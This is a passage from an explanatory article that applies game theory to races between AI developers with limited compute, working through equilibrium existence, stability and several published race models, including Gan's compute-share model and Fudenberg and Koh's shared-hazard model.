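# Can AI development races with limited compute lack a stable equilibrium?

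## What it means for an AI race to have an equilibrium

In an AI race, several developers compete to build more capable artificial intelligence systems than their rivals, or to build them sooner. Much of the competition depends on compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, which every developer has in limited supply. Economists and computer scientists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They usually look first for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. If the race has an equilibrium, a forecaster can try to work out from the developers' incentives how much they will spend. Without one, at least one developer will have a reason to change any set of spending plans the forecaster predicts.

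### Best responses, pure plans and mixed plans

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for contracts worth 100. Each commits either 20 or 40 units of compute, at a cost of 1 per unit. The larger commitment wins all the contracts, and a tie splits them equally. If both commit 20, each nets 30. If one commits 40 and the other 20, the first nets 60 and the second loses 20. If both commit 40, each nets 10. A does better with 40 whatever B does, because A nets 60 instead of 30 if B commits 20, and nets 10 instead of losing 20 if B commits 40. The same holds for B.

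A best response is a plan that does at least as well as any other, given what the rivals do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which each is a best response to the others. This game has exactly one, with both developers at 40. Both would be better off at 20, but 40 is still the equilibrium because neither developer can gain by changing its plan alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. The theory therefore covers an agreement to hold back only if the game includes the bargaining and penalties as moves.

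Committing 40 units is a pure strategy, a plan that names one definite action. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose developers A and B must each back one of two research directions. A, which is ahead, wins if both back the same direction, and B wins if they differ. In each of the four possible pairs of choices, the loser wants to switch. This game, known as matching pennies, does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans that pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both developers toss a fair coin, neither can win more than half the time by doing anything else. A doesn't have to use a real coin, because a definite choice by A looks random to B when B cannot see A's private costs.

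Sometimes a best response is missing for a duller reason. Imagine a regulator who imposes ruinous duties on any training run of 100 units or more, while every unit below that is worth having. Then 99 units is good, 99.9 is better, and no number below 100 is best. For such cases theorists use an approximate equilibrium, a set of plans from which no one can gain more than a stated small amount, written ε, by departing alone. In the notation of Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, the condition for every player *i* and every alternative plan *s′ᵢ* is

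*Vᵢ(s) ≥ Vᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ε*,

where *Vᵢ* is the player's expected payoff, *s* is the full set of plans and *s₋ᵢ* is everybody else's part of it. With ε at zero this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. A forecaster loses very little when only the exact version fails, since a developer at 99.9 units has almost nothing left to gain. The damage is much greater when there is no approximate equilibrium either.

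### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who speak of "the equilibrium" of a race may mean that an equilibrium exists, that it is in pure strategies, that it is the only one, or that it is stable. The first two claims differ, since matching pennies has an equilibrium but none in pure strategies. A pair of invented spending rules illustrates the difference between uniqueness and stability.

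Suppose developers A and B each do best by committing 10 units plus half of whatever the other commits. The only equilibrium is for both to commit 20. If B overshoots to 24, A responds with 22, B comes down to 21, A comes down to 20.5, and both drift back to 20. This equilibrium is stable, meaning that play returns to it after a small disturbance.

If the developers react more strongly to each other, an equilibrium can be unstable. Each now wants to commit 1.5 times its rival's amount minus 10 units, but can't go below zero or above a compute cap (an upper limit on what a developer can commit to the race) of 40. It is still an equilibrium for both to commit 20, since 30 minus 10 is 20. But if B moves to 24, A responds with 26, B with 29, and A with 33.5, and the escalation stops only at the cap. There are also equilibria where both commit 40, because neither can go higher, and where both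 commit zero. The game therefore has three pure-strategy equilibria, but the middle one is useless as a prediction. Whether an equilibrium is stable also depends on the assumption that the developers take turns and respond to the last move they saw. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how players adjust, so anyone who claims that one is stable has to specify this.

Having several equilibria matters less when they all give the players the same expected payoffs. Nash (1950) pointed out in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that this is true of two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it need not be true in general. An AI race is rarely such a game, because both developers can lose money and both can profit from a growing market.

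### When an equilibrium must exist

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof assigns to each combination of mixed strategies the set of all combinations in which every player best-responds to it. A random blend of two best responses is also a best response, so this set is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so when combinations converge to a limit, any limit of best responses to them is a best response to that limit. Shizuo Kakutani had already shown that a mapping with these properties has a fixed point, which here is a combination that belongs to its own set. Each player's strategy in that combination is a best response to the others, so the combination is an equilibrium.

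Compute can be divided finely, and theorists usually treat the amount as a continuous number. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) credits the matching result for continuous choices to Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg, citing a 1952 paper for each. Under this result, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if each player's set of choices is compact and convex, and each player's payoff is continuous in everyone's choices and quasi-concave in the player's own. For an amount of compute, compact means closed and bounded, and convex means that any amount between two permitted amounts is also permitted.

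Each condition rules out a particular problem. Boundedness stops players from raising their choice indefinitely. Closedness means that the permitted range includes its endpoints. The regulator's threshold violated this condition because a developer could approach 100 units but not use them. Continuity rules out jumps, where a tiny change in a player's choice produces a large change in a payoff. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) lists familiar examples from economics: a bidder raises an offer just enough to stop losing, a shop's price rises slightly above its cheapest rival's, or a producer can avoid fixed costs only by producing nothing. Payoffs also jump in contests where committing slightly more compute wins the whole prize.

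A payoff is quasi-concave in a player's own choice if, for any payoff level, the choices that reach at least that level form one unbroken range. In practice, this means the payoff has a single peak or plateau. Suppose instead that A's payoff has two peaks, one at 10 units (a small specialist) and one at 90 (a full contender), with poor results in between. A prefers 90 if B commits less than 50, prefers 10 if B commits more, and is indifferent at exactly 50. B loses the square of the gap between their commitments, so B tries to match A. If A commits 90, B commits 90, so A drops to 10, B follows, and A returns to 90. No pair of definite amounts is an equilibrium, because B always matches A, while A's best response jumps between 90 and 10 and never equals B's amount.

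Allowing mixed strategies restores an equilibrium. If A tosses a coin to choose between 10 and 90, B's best response is the average, 50, and when B chooses 50, A can do no better than toss the coin. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game with compact choice sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, even if the payoffs are not quasi-concave. A player's expected payoff is a weighted average, so it is linear in the player's own probabilities, and linear functions are quasi-concave. Zheng (2021), in *Game Theory*, gives the intuition by replacing the continuous range with a finite grid, where Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. As the grid gets finer, these equilibria lead to an equilibrium of the continuous game.

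All these conditions are sufficient, but none is necessary. A game whose payoffs are not quasi-concave may still have a pure equilibrium, as *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (2009) points out for radio networks. Showing that an AI race violates a condition therefore only removes the guarantee of an equilibrium, and proving that the race has none requires a separate argument.

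### The largest-integer game

The best-known game with no equilibrium looks like a spending race without costs. Two players each name a whole number at the same time, and the larger number wins. *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (Capraro, 2011) sets the payoffs at 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a tie. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) traces the game to a 1945 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald.

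No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because a player who has lost or tied could have named a larger number. Randomising does not help. Suppose B draws a number from a fixed probability distribution. Because the probabilities add up to 1, there is some number that B exceeds less than one time in a thousand. A can name the next number up and almost always win. B can do the same to any distribution A picks. Since the payoffs sum to zero, at least one player is getting zero or less and could get nearly 1 by switching. So there is no approximate equilibrium for any ε below 1.

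Now suppose neither player can name a number above 100. Naming 100 never loses, and it wins against any smaller number. The only equilibrium is for both players to name 100 and tie. This equilibrium is in pure strategies, and it is stable because if one player drops to 99, the other's best response is still 100. A compute cap has turned a game with no equilibrium into one where all four claims hold. If the caps are unequal, so that A can go up to 100 but B only to 80, A wins with any number from 81 up. There are then many equilibria, and A wins in all of them.

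Even without a hard limit, costs can bound how much compute a developer would choose to commit. Unlike naming a number, using compute costs money, and a developer that pays 1 per unit for a chance at a prize worth 100 has no reason to commit more than 100 units. *A game theoretic treatment of contagion in trade networks* uses costs in this way to find best responses when investment has no upper bound. It assumes that marginal costs rise and marginal benefits fall until any further investment reduces the payoff.

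Khan and colleagues dispute the usual reading of the game by proving that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use "finitely additive" strategies, which relax an ordinary rule of probability. In the largest-integer game, such a strategy can give every single number a probability of zero and still have a total probability of 1. The equilibria that arise as limits of finite versions of the game can then produce a tie or a sure win for either side. Khan and colleagues interpret a tie as two players being equally good at naming large numbers, and a sure win as one being better. They also prove a property they call stability, but it describes how the set of equilibria responds to slight changes in payoffs, not whether play returns after a disturbance. The theorem shows that "no equilibrium" always means "no equilibrium in the strategies this model allows". I would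 not use it for a forecast, though, because no machine can draw a number from a distribution that gives every number zero probability.

A compute budget bounds the players' choices but does not remove jumps in payoffs, which can still prevent an equilibrium. In a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, which Khan and colleagues also discuss, each player picks a number between 0 and 1, yet the game has no approximate equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies. Some games with jumps do have equilibria, and Reny reviews conditions weaker than continuity that are often sufficient. One set of conditions applies to games with compact, convex choices and quasi-concave payoffs. It requires that each player can secure nearly the same payoff when rivals shift slightly, and that whenever one player's payoff jumps down, some other player's jumps up. Price wars between two firms meet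 both requirements. When the players are themselves programs, a limit on computation does not always help either, because, as Halpern and colleagues show, randomising can use up steps that a player needs elsewhere.

### What a compute budget contains

A developer's compute budget is the most computing capacity it can use in a given period across research, training and inference. Research covers experiments and trial runs. Training produces the model, first by pre-training on large amounts of data and then by post-training, which shapes its behaviour and skills. Inference is running finished models, mostly to serve users.

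The three uses compete because they draw on much the same hardware, and a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how the same chips can then run copies of the model, and cites an estimate of "millions" of simultaneous copies from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, since training gains a lot from having them in one data centre while inference can spread across many sites.

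A plan allocates compute *r* to research, *t* to training and *s* to serving, where none of the three is negative and *r + t + s ≤ C*, the compute budget. The set of such plans is closed, bounded and convex, so the existence theorems' conditions on choices hold for any fixed budget. If a race with fixed budgets has no equilibrium, the cause must therefore be its payoffs.

Because of inference scaling, developers can no longer treat serving models as something that happens after the race for capability. Models that reason at length before answering use more compute per question and often answer better, so a developer can improve capability by using more compute when the model answers, as well as in training. Ord offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves capability about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. This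 rough estimate dates from early 2025, and Ord warns against relying on it too much. Extra inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and the gains from many techniques level off.

Suppose a fivefold larger training run improves a model about as much as tenfold inference on every question. A developer with 100 units of compute uses 50 for research, 10 for training and 40 for serving. The larger training run would need 40 more units, which the developer could take from research. Tenfold inference would need 360 more, unless the developer turned away nine tenths of its usage. A smaller rival that trains at the same scale but uses only 2 units for serving would need just 18 more for tenfold inference. The best division of compute differs between the two because they have different numbers of users, and how many users each one has depends partly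 on how good the other's model is.

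## The case that an equilibrium exists: dividing compute when rewards are gradual

In many models of the AI race, each side chooses once, without seeing what the others chose. These models resemble the games covered by Nash's and Glicksberg's existence theorems. In the simplest ones, each side has two options, so an equilibrium always exists and the debate is about which one to expect. In others, developers divide a limited stock of compute or effort, and whether an equilibrium exists can depend on how abruptly a small lead changes who wins.

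### Race or pause

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most tasks. In their report for RAND, an American research organisation, each country can either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, because a dangerous system threatens everyone.

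Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. It gains 16 (0.2 times the gap of 80) and loses 10, so it gets 66 instead of 60. If the other country is already accelerating, both lose the 10 anyway, and a country gets 50 if it accelerates too but 34 if it holds back. So both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game in which both developers committed 40 units.

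Now raise c to 30. Accelerating alone pays 46 instead of 60, so it is an equilibrium for both to stay at baseline. It is also an equilibrium for both to accelerate, because a country that expects the other to accelerate gets 30 by doing the same and 14 by holding back. In general the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*,

and it has two pure-strategy equilibria if the inequality runs the other way. In the second case there is a mixed equilibrium too, where each country picks baseline with probability 8/15. It is unstable, because as soon as one country leans further towards either pace, the other does best to choose that pace outright.

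Abraham and colleagues then add rewards that the countries earn before AGI arrives. Each country commits to one pace for the whole race, and p is the chance that AGI fails to arrive in a given round. With c at 10 and p at 0.9, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if baseline development earns about 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. Other values can make each country prefer to do the opposite of its rival, but there is still a pure equilibrium in which one accelerates and the other holds back. Every symmetric game with two players and two options has at least one pure equilibrium.

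*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) drops the assumption that the two sides are equal. One state leads by some capability gap, and each state either pauses or races. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, which lowers both states' payoffs by C, where a safe win is worth 1. The leader's chance of winning rises smoothly with the gap, and a parameter for technological uncertainty sets how gradual the rise is.

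When two states are level, the prize is winner-takes-all and uncertainty is 0.1, a value that Roussel and colleagues use, their formulas make mutual racing the only equilibrium if C is below about 1.6 and mutual pausing the only one if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, both are equilibria. If one state instead leads by 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A pure equilibrium always exists because whether a state leans towards copying its rival or opposing it depends on a quantity that has the same value for both states. This rules out the conflict in matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ.

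Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost of losing control of AI, C, is rising. They cite open letters from 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new national safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but it doesn't measure C. The size of the rise matters because two evenly matched states would still race if C rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

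People disagree about which game this is partly because they have different ideas of what the cautious option means. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, assumes that if neither side builds a superintelligent system, nothing happens. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below a threshold, which is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Above that threshold, the game has the same two equilibria as the RAND model with a high c. The harm from losing doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses to a rival that has paused. In the RAND model, someone gets AGI even if both countries hold back, so the fear of coming second still affects whether racing is worthwhile. Two people can therefore agree about the risks and still disagree about the game if one thinks a pause would stop development and the other thinks it would only slow it.

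In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the claim that racing is the dominant choice. They argue that its risks are larger and its rewards smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The first two points change the payoffs, but the third applies only if a rival can react, which it can't do when both sides choose at the same time.

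### A leader that stays only just ahead

Race-or-pause games don't model how players divide their effort. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team starts with capability c and scores c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

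Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking would then pay it slightly less than s − Δ, and staying behind pays (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

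*s = Δ/e*,

or total safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%.

The leader limits itself to 0.4 only if the second team is right behind it. The second team must therefore be at 0.2, where the two scores are equal and the result depends on who wins a tie. Armstrong and colleagues state that the top team always wins, but they give no rule for ties. If ties go to the more capable team, 0.4 and 0.2 is an exact equilibrium. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the winner's payoff to any team with the top score. Taken literally, this rule makes both tied teams winners, and 0.4 and 0.2 is again an equilibrium.

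Under either rule for ties, there are other equilibria besides the one the formula gives. If the leader wins ties, the leader's safety can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, with the second team's exactly 0.2 lower. If both teams win ties, the leader's safety can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The formula gives 0.4, the only level in both ranges.

If a coin toss decides ties, there is no exact pure equilibrium. The leader would rather go slightly below 0.4 than risk the toss, but no level below 0.4 is best, because a level closer to 0.4 is always better. The same problem arose with the regulator's threshold at 100 units, and it matters just as little here. With the leader at 0.399 and the second team at 0.2, neither can gain more than 0.001 by changing its level alone. Ties cause more trouble in contests where the losers cannot recover their effort, which a later section covers.

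Uncertainty can remove the jump in a team's chance of winning. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and no team knows even its own. Cutting safety slightly then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and in equilibrium all *n* teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (total safety). With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each chooses 0.5, and no other level does better against a rival at 0.5. The risk of disaster is then 50%. If capabilities are public, the average risk is 67%, because the leader often finds a rival close behind.

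Bova and colleagues use the public-information version to test a policy called a Windfall Clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has a similar effect to lowering enmity. If the teams in the example pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80% of keeping the money, the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. Even if the exact numbers are wrong, the prediction is useful because it shows whether a policy would raise or lower safety.

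### Splitting a fixed stock of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's capability is fixed before the race starts, so the model can't show what happens if developers get more compute. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk of doom from the resulting AGI rises.

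In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the winning firm only when the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that achieving AGI is worth −2 to the winner, counting both the profits and the chance of catastrophe, and −10 to a firm if a rival achieves it first. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects the others to continue does better by racing.

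Whether extra resources make AGI safer also depends on the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size, they also make it safer when it arrives, because firms spend some of the increase on safety. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous, plausibly because a firm that expects to end up worse off even if it wins has less to protect. Limits on compute, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers, because AGI would arrive later but with less safety work behind it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest combining resource policy with measures to limit the number of competitors.

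### Shares of compute over a fixed race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works directly with compute. Each developer has its own stock, K, which doubles every six months whatever the developer does. At every moment it divides the stock among research, safety and customers:

*i + x + s = 1*,

where *i* is the share that serves customers, *x* the share for capability research (which includes training) and *s* the share for safety research. Gan sets *s* at 5%. The only choice left is a single value of *x* between 0 and 95%, which the developer keeps for the whole race.

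The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period. Capability, F, starts at 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Its speed is

*dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε*.

The term φ(F) grows tenfold over the period, because better models help with research. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. Slowing down therefore delays a developer less than it seems. A developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, because it does more of the work later, when it has more compute.

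Two things make developers want to slow down or speed up. One is the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every developer's stake. Part of that risk builds up for every month that a dangerous model exists, and part comes from each step up in capability. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both, so going slower usually helps. The other is a commercial prize. Developer *n*, which arrives at time *Tₙ*, wins it with probability

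*pₙ = exp(−κTₙ) / Σ exp(−κTₘ)*,

where the sum covers all developers. This is a logit rule, and κ is a measure of contest steepness, or how sharply a small lead raises the chance of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. A tie gives each an equal chance, and nothing jumps.

Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the risk before a developer accepts it. At a discount rate *r* of 0.25% a month, an industry that sets one research share for everyone needs a cut of only 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A developer choosing alone needs much more. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only its own part of the hazard that its speed adds. It also takes winning chances from its rivals. With *N* developers, it accepts the delay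 only if the cut is at least

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*,

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers and π at one half, this comes to 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule. Gan's main results are as follows.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One common research share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
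| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, half the contest steepness | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three developers, twice the contest steepness | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months in the first row is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then picked the contest steepness that makes three racing developers choose 50%. The model adds the comparison with 69 months and the finding that impatience and shared risk can't explain such a fast race without a prize for speed. The prize matters less if the danger is lower. Removing it closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule in the main case,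 but 69% if the risk at full speed is 25%. If Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard it causes, the prize accounts for only 39% and 20% of the gap in these two cases.

The common rule's 0.06% also follows from leaving service income out of the developers' payoffs, even though customers get nearly all the compute in that case. Developers in this model limit research because they fear catastrophe. A real developer also loses revenue when it moves chips from customers to research, and Gan acknowledges that including service income could change the equilibrium speed.

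### Whether Gan's equilibrium exists

Gan doesn't prove that his race has an equilibrium. His first proposition gives a condition that any equilibrium must meet if all developers choose the same share and that share is not at a limit. He then checks numerically that no developer could gain by departing from the equilibria he reports. These checks support the numbers in the table, but he notes that they don't rule out other equilibria. If safety research is half as productive as in the main case, none of the shares he tested is an equilibrium when every developer chooses it.

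The payoffs in Gan's model change continuously with the research shares. If each developer must put at least some small minimum into research, the permitted shares form a closed range, and Glicksberg's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, though developers may randomise or choose different shares. With that minimum, the case with less productive safety research still has an equilibrium, even though it lacks a symmetric pure one.

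The main equilibrium also appears to be stable. At Gan's values, a small change by one developer has no first-order effect on its rivals' best choices, so they stay close to 50% and the developer that moved does best to return. Larger changes do affect rivals, as when one developer cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two slow from 50% to 35%. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up. In the Chicago model, by contrast, competitors slow down if one firm credibly promises to do so.

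Gan reports another failure, which is less serious than it looks. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest steepness makes putting 50% of compute into research an equilibrium. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also exposes developers to dangerous models for longer. In an 18-month takeoff with half of compute in research, the added knowledge removes 10.8 points of hazard a month and the longer exposure adds 2.6. In a 9-month takeoff, the knowledge removes almost the same amount, 11.0, but the exposure adds 6.4, because the same total danger falls within fewer months.

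As a result, in the 9-month case the value of an extra month of delay is highest at a research share of 16% and falls after that. Gan can still choose a contest steepness that makes the costs and benefits balance at 50%, but the developer's payoff is then at a local minimum. If the developer does a little more research, delay is worth less, so it wants to do even more, and the reverse happens if it does a little less. Against rivals at 50%, a developer does better by cutting its research share almost to zero or raising it to the 95% limit.

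This only shows that the assumed 50% share doesn't fit a short takeoff. If Gan keeps the contest steepness at 0.075 and lets the developers choose their shares, there is still an equilibrium. When the period would have lasted 9 or 12 months at the original 50%, they all choose 95% and finish in 7.0 or 9.4 months instead. The 50% target also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because with so little danger, the developers' impatience is enough to push them past 50% even without a prize for speed.

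The larger difficulty for a forecaster is that the equilibrium is very sensitive to the steepness of the contest. Halving the steepness cuts the research share from 50% to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to the limit. The steepness depends on how much a one-month lead improves a developer's chance of winning the market, which nobody can currently measure.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

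Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. In his model each developer is still free to choose its research share, and the prize for speed is as large as before, so the equilibrium stays at a 50% research share and 18 months. The audits could still reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. If every developer's safety share went from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It doesn't fall further partly because the developers respond by raising research to 75%, all the compute they have left. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%.

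The conclusion depends on assuming that audits affect only safety effort. The model leaves out auditors whose objections hold up a training run, which would slow a developer directly. Gan also finds that a voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't last, because each developer would gain by breaking it. If only one developer kept its promise, the risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule achieves.

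Besides a common rule, Gan finds one other way to slow the race to the coordinated pace, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would bear the full consequences of its own research. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings private, which restores part of the reward for speed.

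## The case that equilibria exist but there are several: races in which developers watch each other

In the models of the last section, each side chooses once, so a developer must decide whether to hold back without seeing whether its rival will. Real developers release models and order chips over several years, and change their plans when a rival pulls ahead or slows down. Economists can include these responses by modelling the race as a game over time. The AI races they have modelled this way have equilibria, but the same race can have one in which everyone races and another in which everyone holds back.

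### Plans that respond to rivals

In a game over time, a plan names an action for everything that might have happened so far. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain at the start by changing its plan alone, so it allows threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose developer B threatens to sell its service at a ruinous loss unless A leaves the market, but would back down if A stayed. If A believes the threat and leaves, B never has to act on it, and neither can gain by changing its plan alone.

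A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because each plan must be a best response after every history, including histories that the equilibrium plans never lead to. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which plans depend only on the current state, such as each developer's capability, so past behaviour matters only if it changed the state.

A race with finitely many states and actions always has a Markov perfect equilibrium if developers discount future payoffs. *The Power Game* (2026), a draft paper on compute and the AI race, applies this result, Fink's theorem, to two laboratories. If the laboratories know what each possible next state is worth to them, their current choice is an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. In a race with a last period, they can work backwards from that period to find these values. Without a last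 period, the values and the equilibrium depend on each other. Fink's theorem guarantees that at least one combination of values and mixed strategies is consistent, but not that there is only one.

### Patent races

Economists studied research races decades before the current competition in AI. In early models of patent races, from around 1980, each firm chose once how much to invest. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites later models by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1985 and 1987), in which firms observe each other's progress and respond to it. These models cover pre-emption (a firm hurries to get ahead before its rival does), leapfrogging (a laggard jumps past the leader) and laggards who become discouraged.

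A simple hypothetical race between two developers, A and B, shows how the three effects arise. The first to complete three steps wins 100, and they split the prize if they finish together. Each month, a developer either pays 20 to complete one step or drops out for good. If A starts one step ahead, it will finish first whatever B does, so B drops out immediately. A then spends only 40 to win the prize, which gives developers a reason to hurry for an early lead. If B had a one-in-four chance of completing all three steps in a single month, it would stay in for at least that month, paying 20 for an expected prize of 25.

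Now suppose they start level and every step takes a month. If both enter, each spends 60 for an expected 50. Neither can count on the other to give up later, because after the first step each has 40 left to pay and still expects 50. The race therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where only A races and one where only B races. The prize and the costs are the same for both developers, so a forecaster can't use them to predict which equilibrium will occur.

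### A race with a shared danger

The patent-race models have no danger that grows with the technology. Fudenberg and Koh add one in a paper that followed public calls by AI executives in September 2026 to slow frontier development. Two developers each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and each one's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable developer is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both developers' profits. The rate at which this happens, called the hazard, is zero at or below the threshold and never falls as the distance above it grows.

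Until a disaster, developer *i* earns profits at the rate

*exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)*,

where *j* is the rival and α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Each developer maximises its profits, discounted at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model compute, but one can read the top speed in their model as the fastest a developer can go on its compute budget. On that reading, both developers have the same budget. Their chips also have no other use, such as serving customers, because racing costs nothing in the model.

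Under the first pair of plans, the racing plans, both developers always go at full speed. Under the second, the pacing plans, a developer that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Once the developers are level at the threshold, both advance at speed g and face no risk.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and *r* at 3, so a profit one unit of time away is worth about 5% of the same profit today. For simplicity, assume the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Two level developers' profits grow at rate 0.5 if they pace and at rate 1 if they race, but racing exposes them to the hazard. Racing is better for both if λ is below 0.5. Either developer can also guarantee itself at least the payoff from both racing by racing itself, whatever its rival does, because a slower rival takes less of its profits and leaves the risk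 unchanged. So if λ is below 0.5, no equilibrium can keep them pacing forever.

The comparison is different for a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from 1 to 0.5, its own progress adds 1 less to its profit growth, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In return it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above 1. Both pairs of plans are Markov perfect equilibria if

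*(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α*,

which here means a hazard between 0.5 and 1. The gap between the two limits comes from β. When both slow down together, each is also spared some of the damage from its rival's progress, and a developer that slows down alone is not.

Above a hazard of 1, the pacing plans are still an equilibrium but the racing plans aren't. There may be other equilibria there among plans that nobody has examined. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

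### One slowdown, two results

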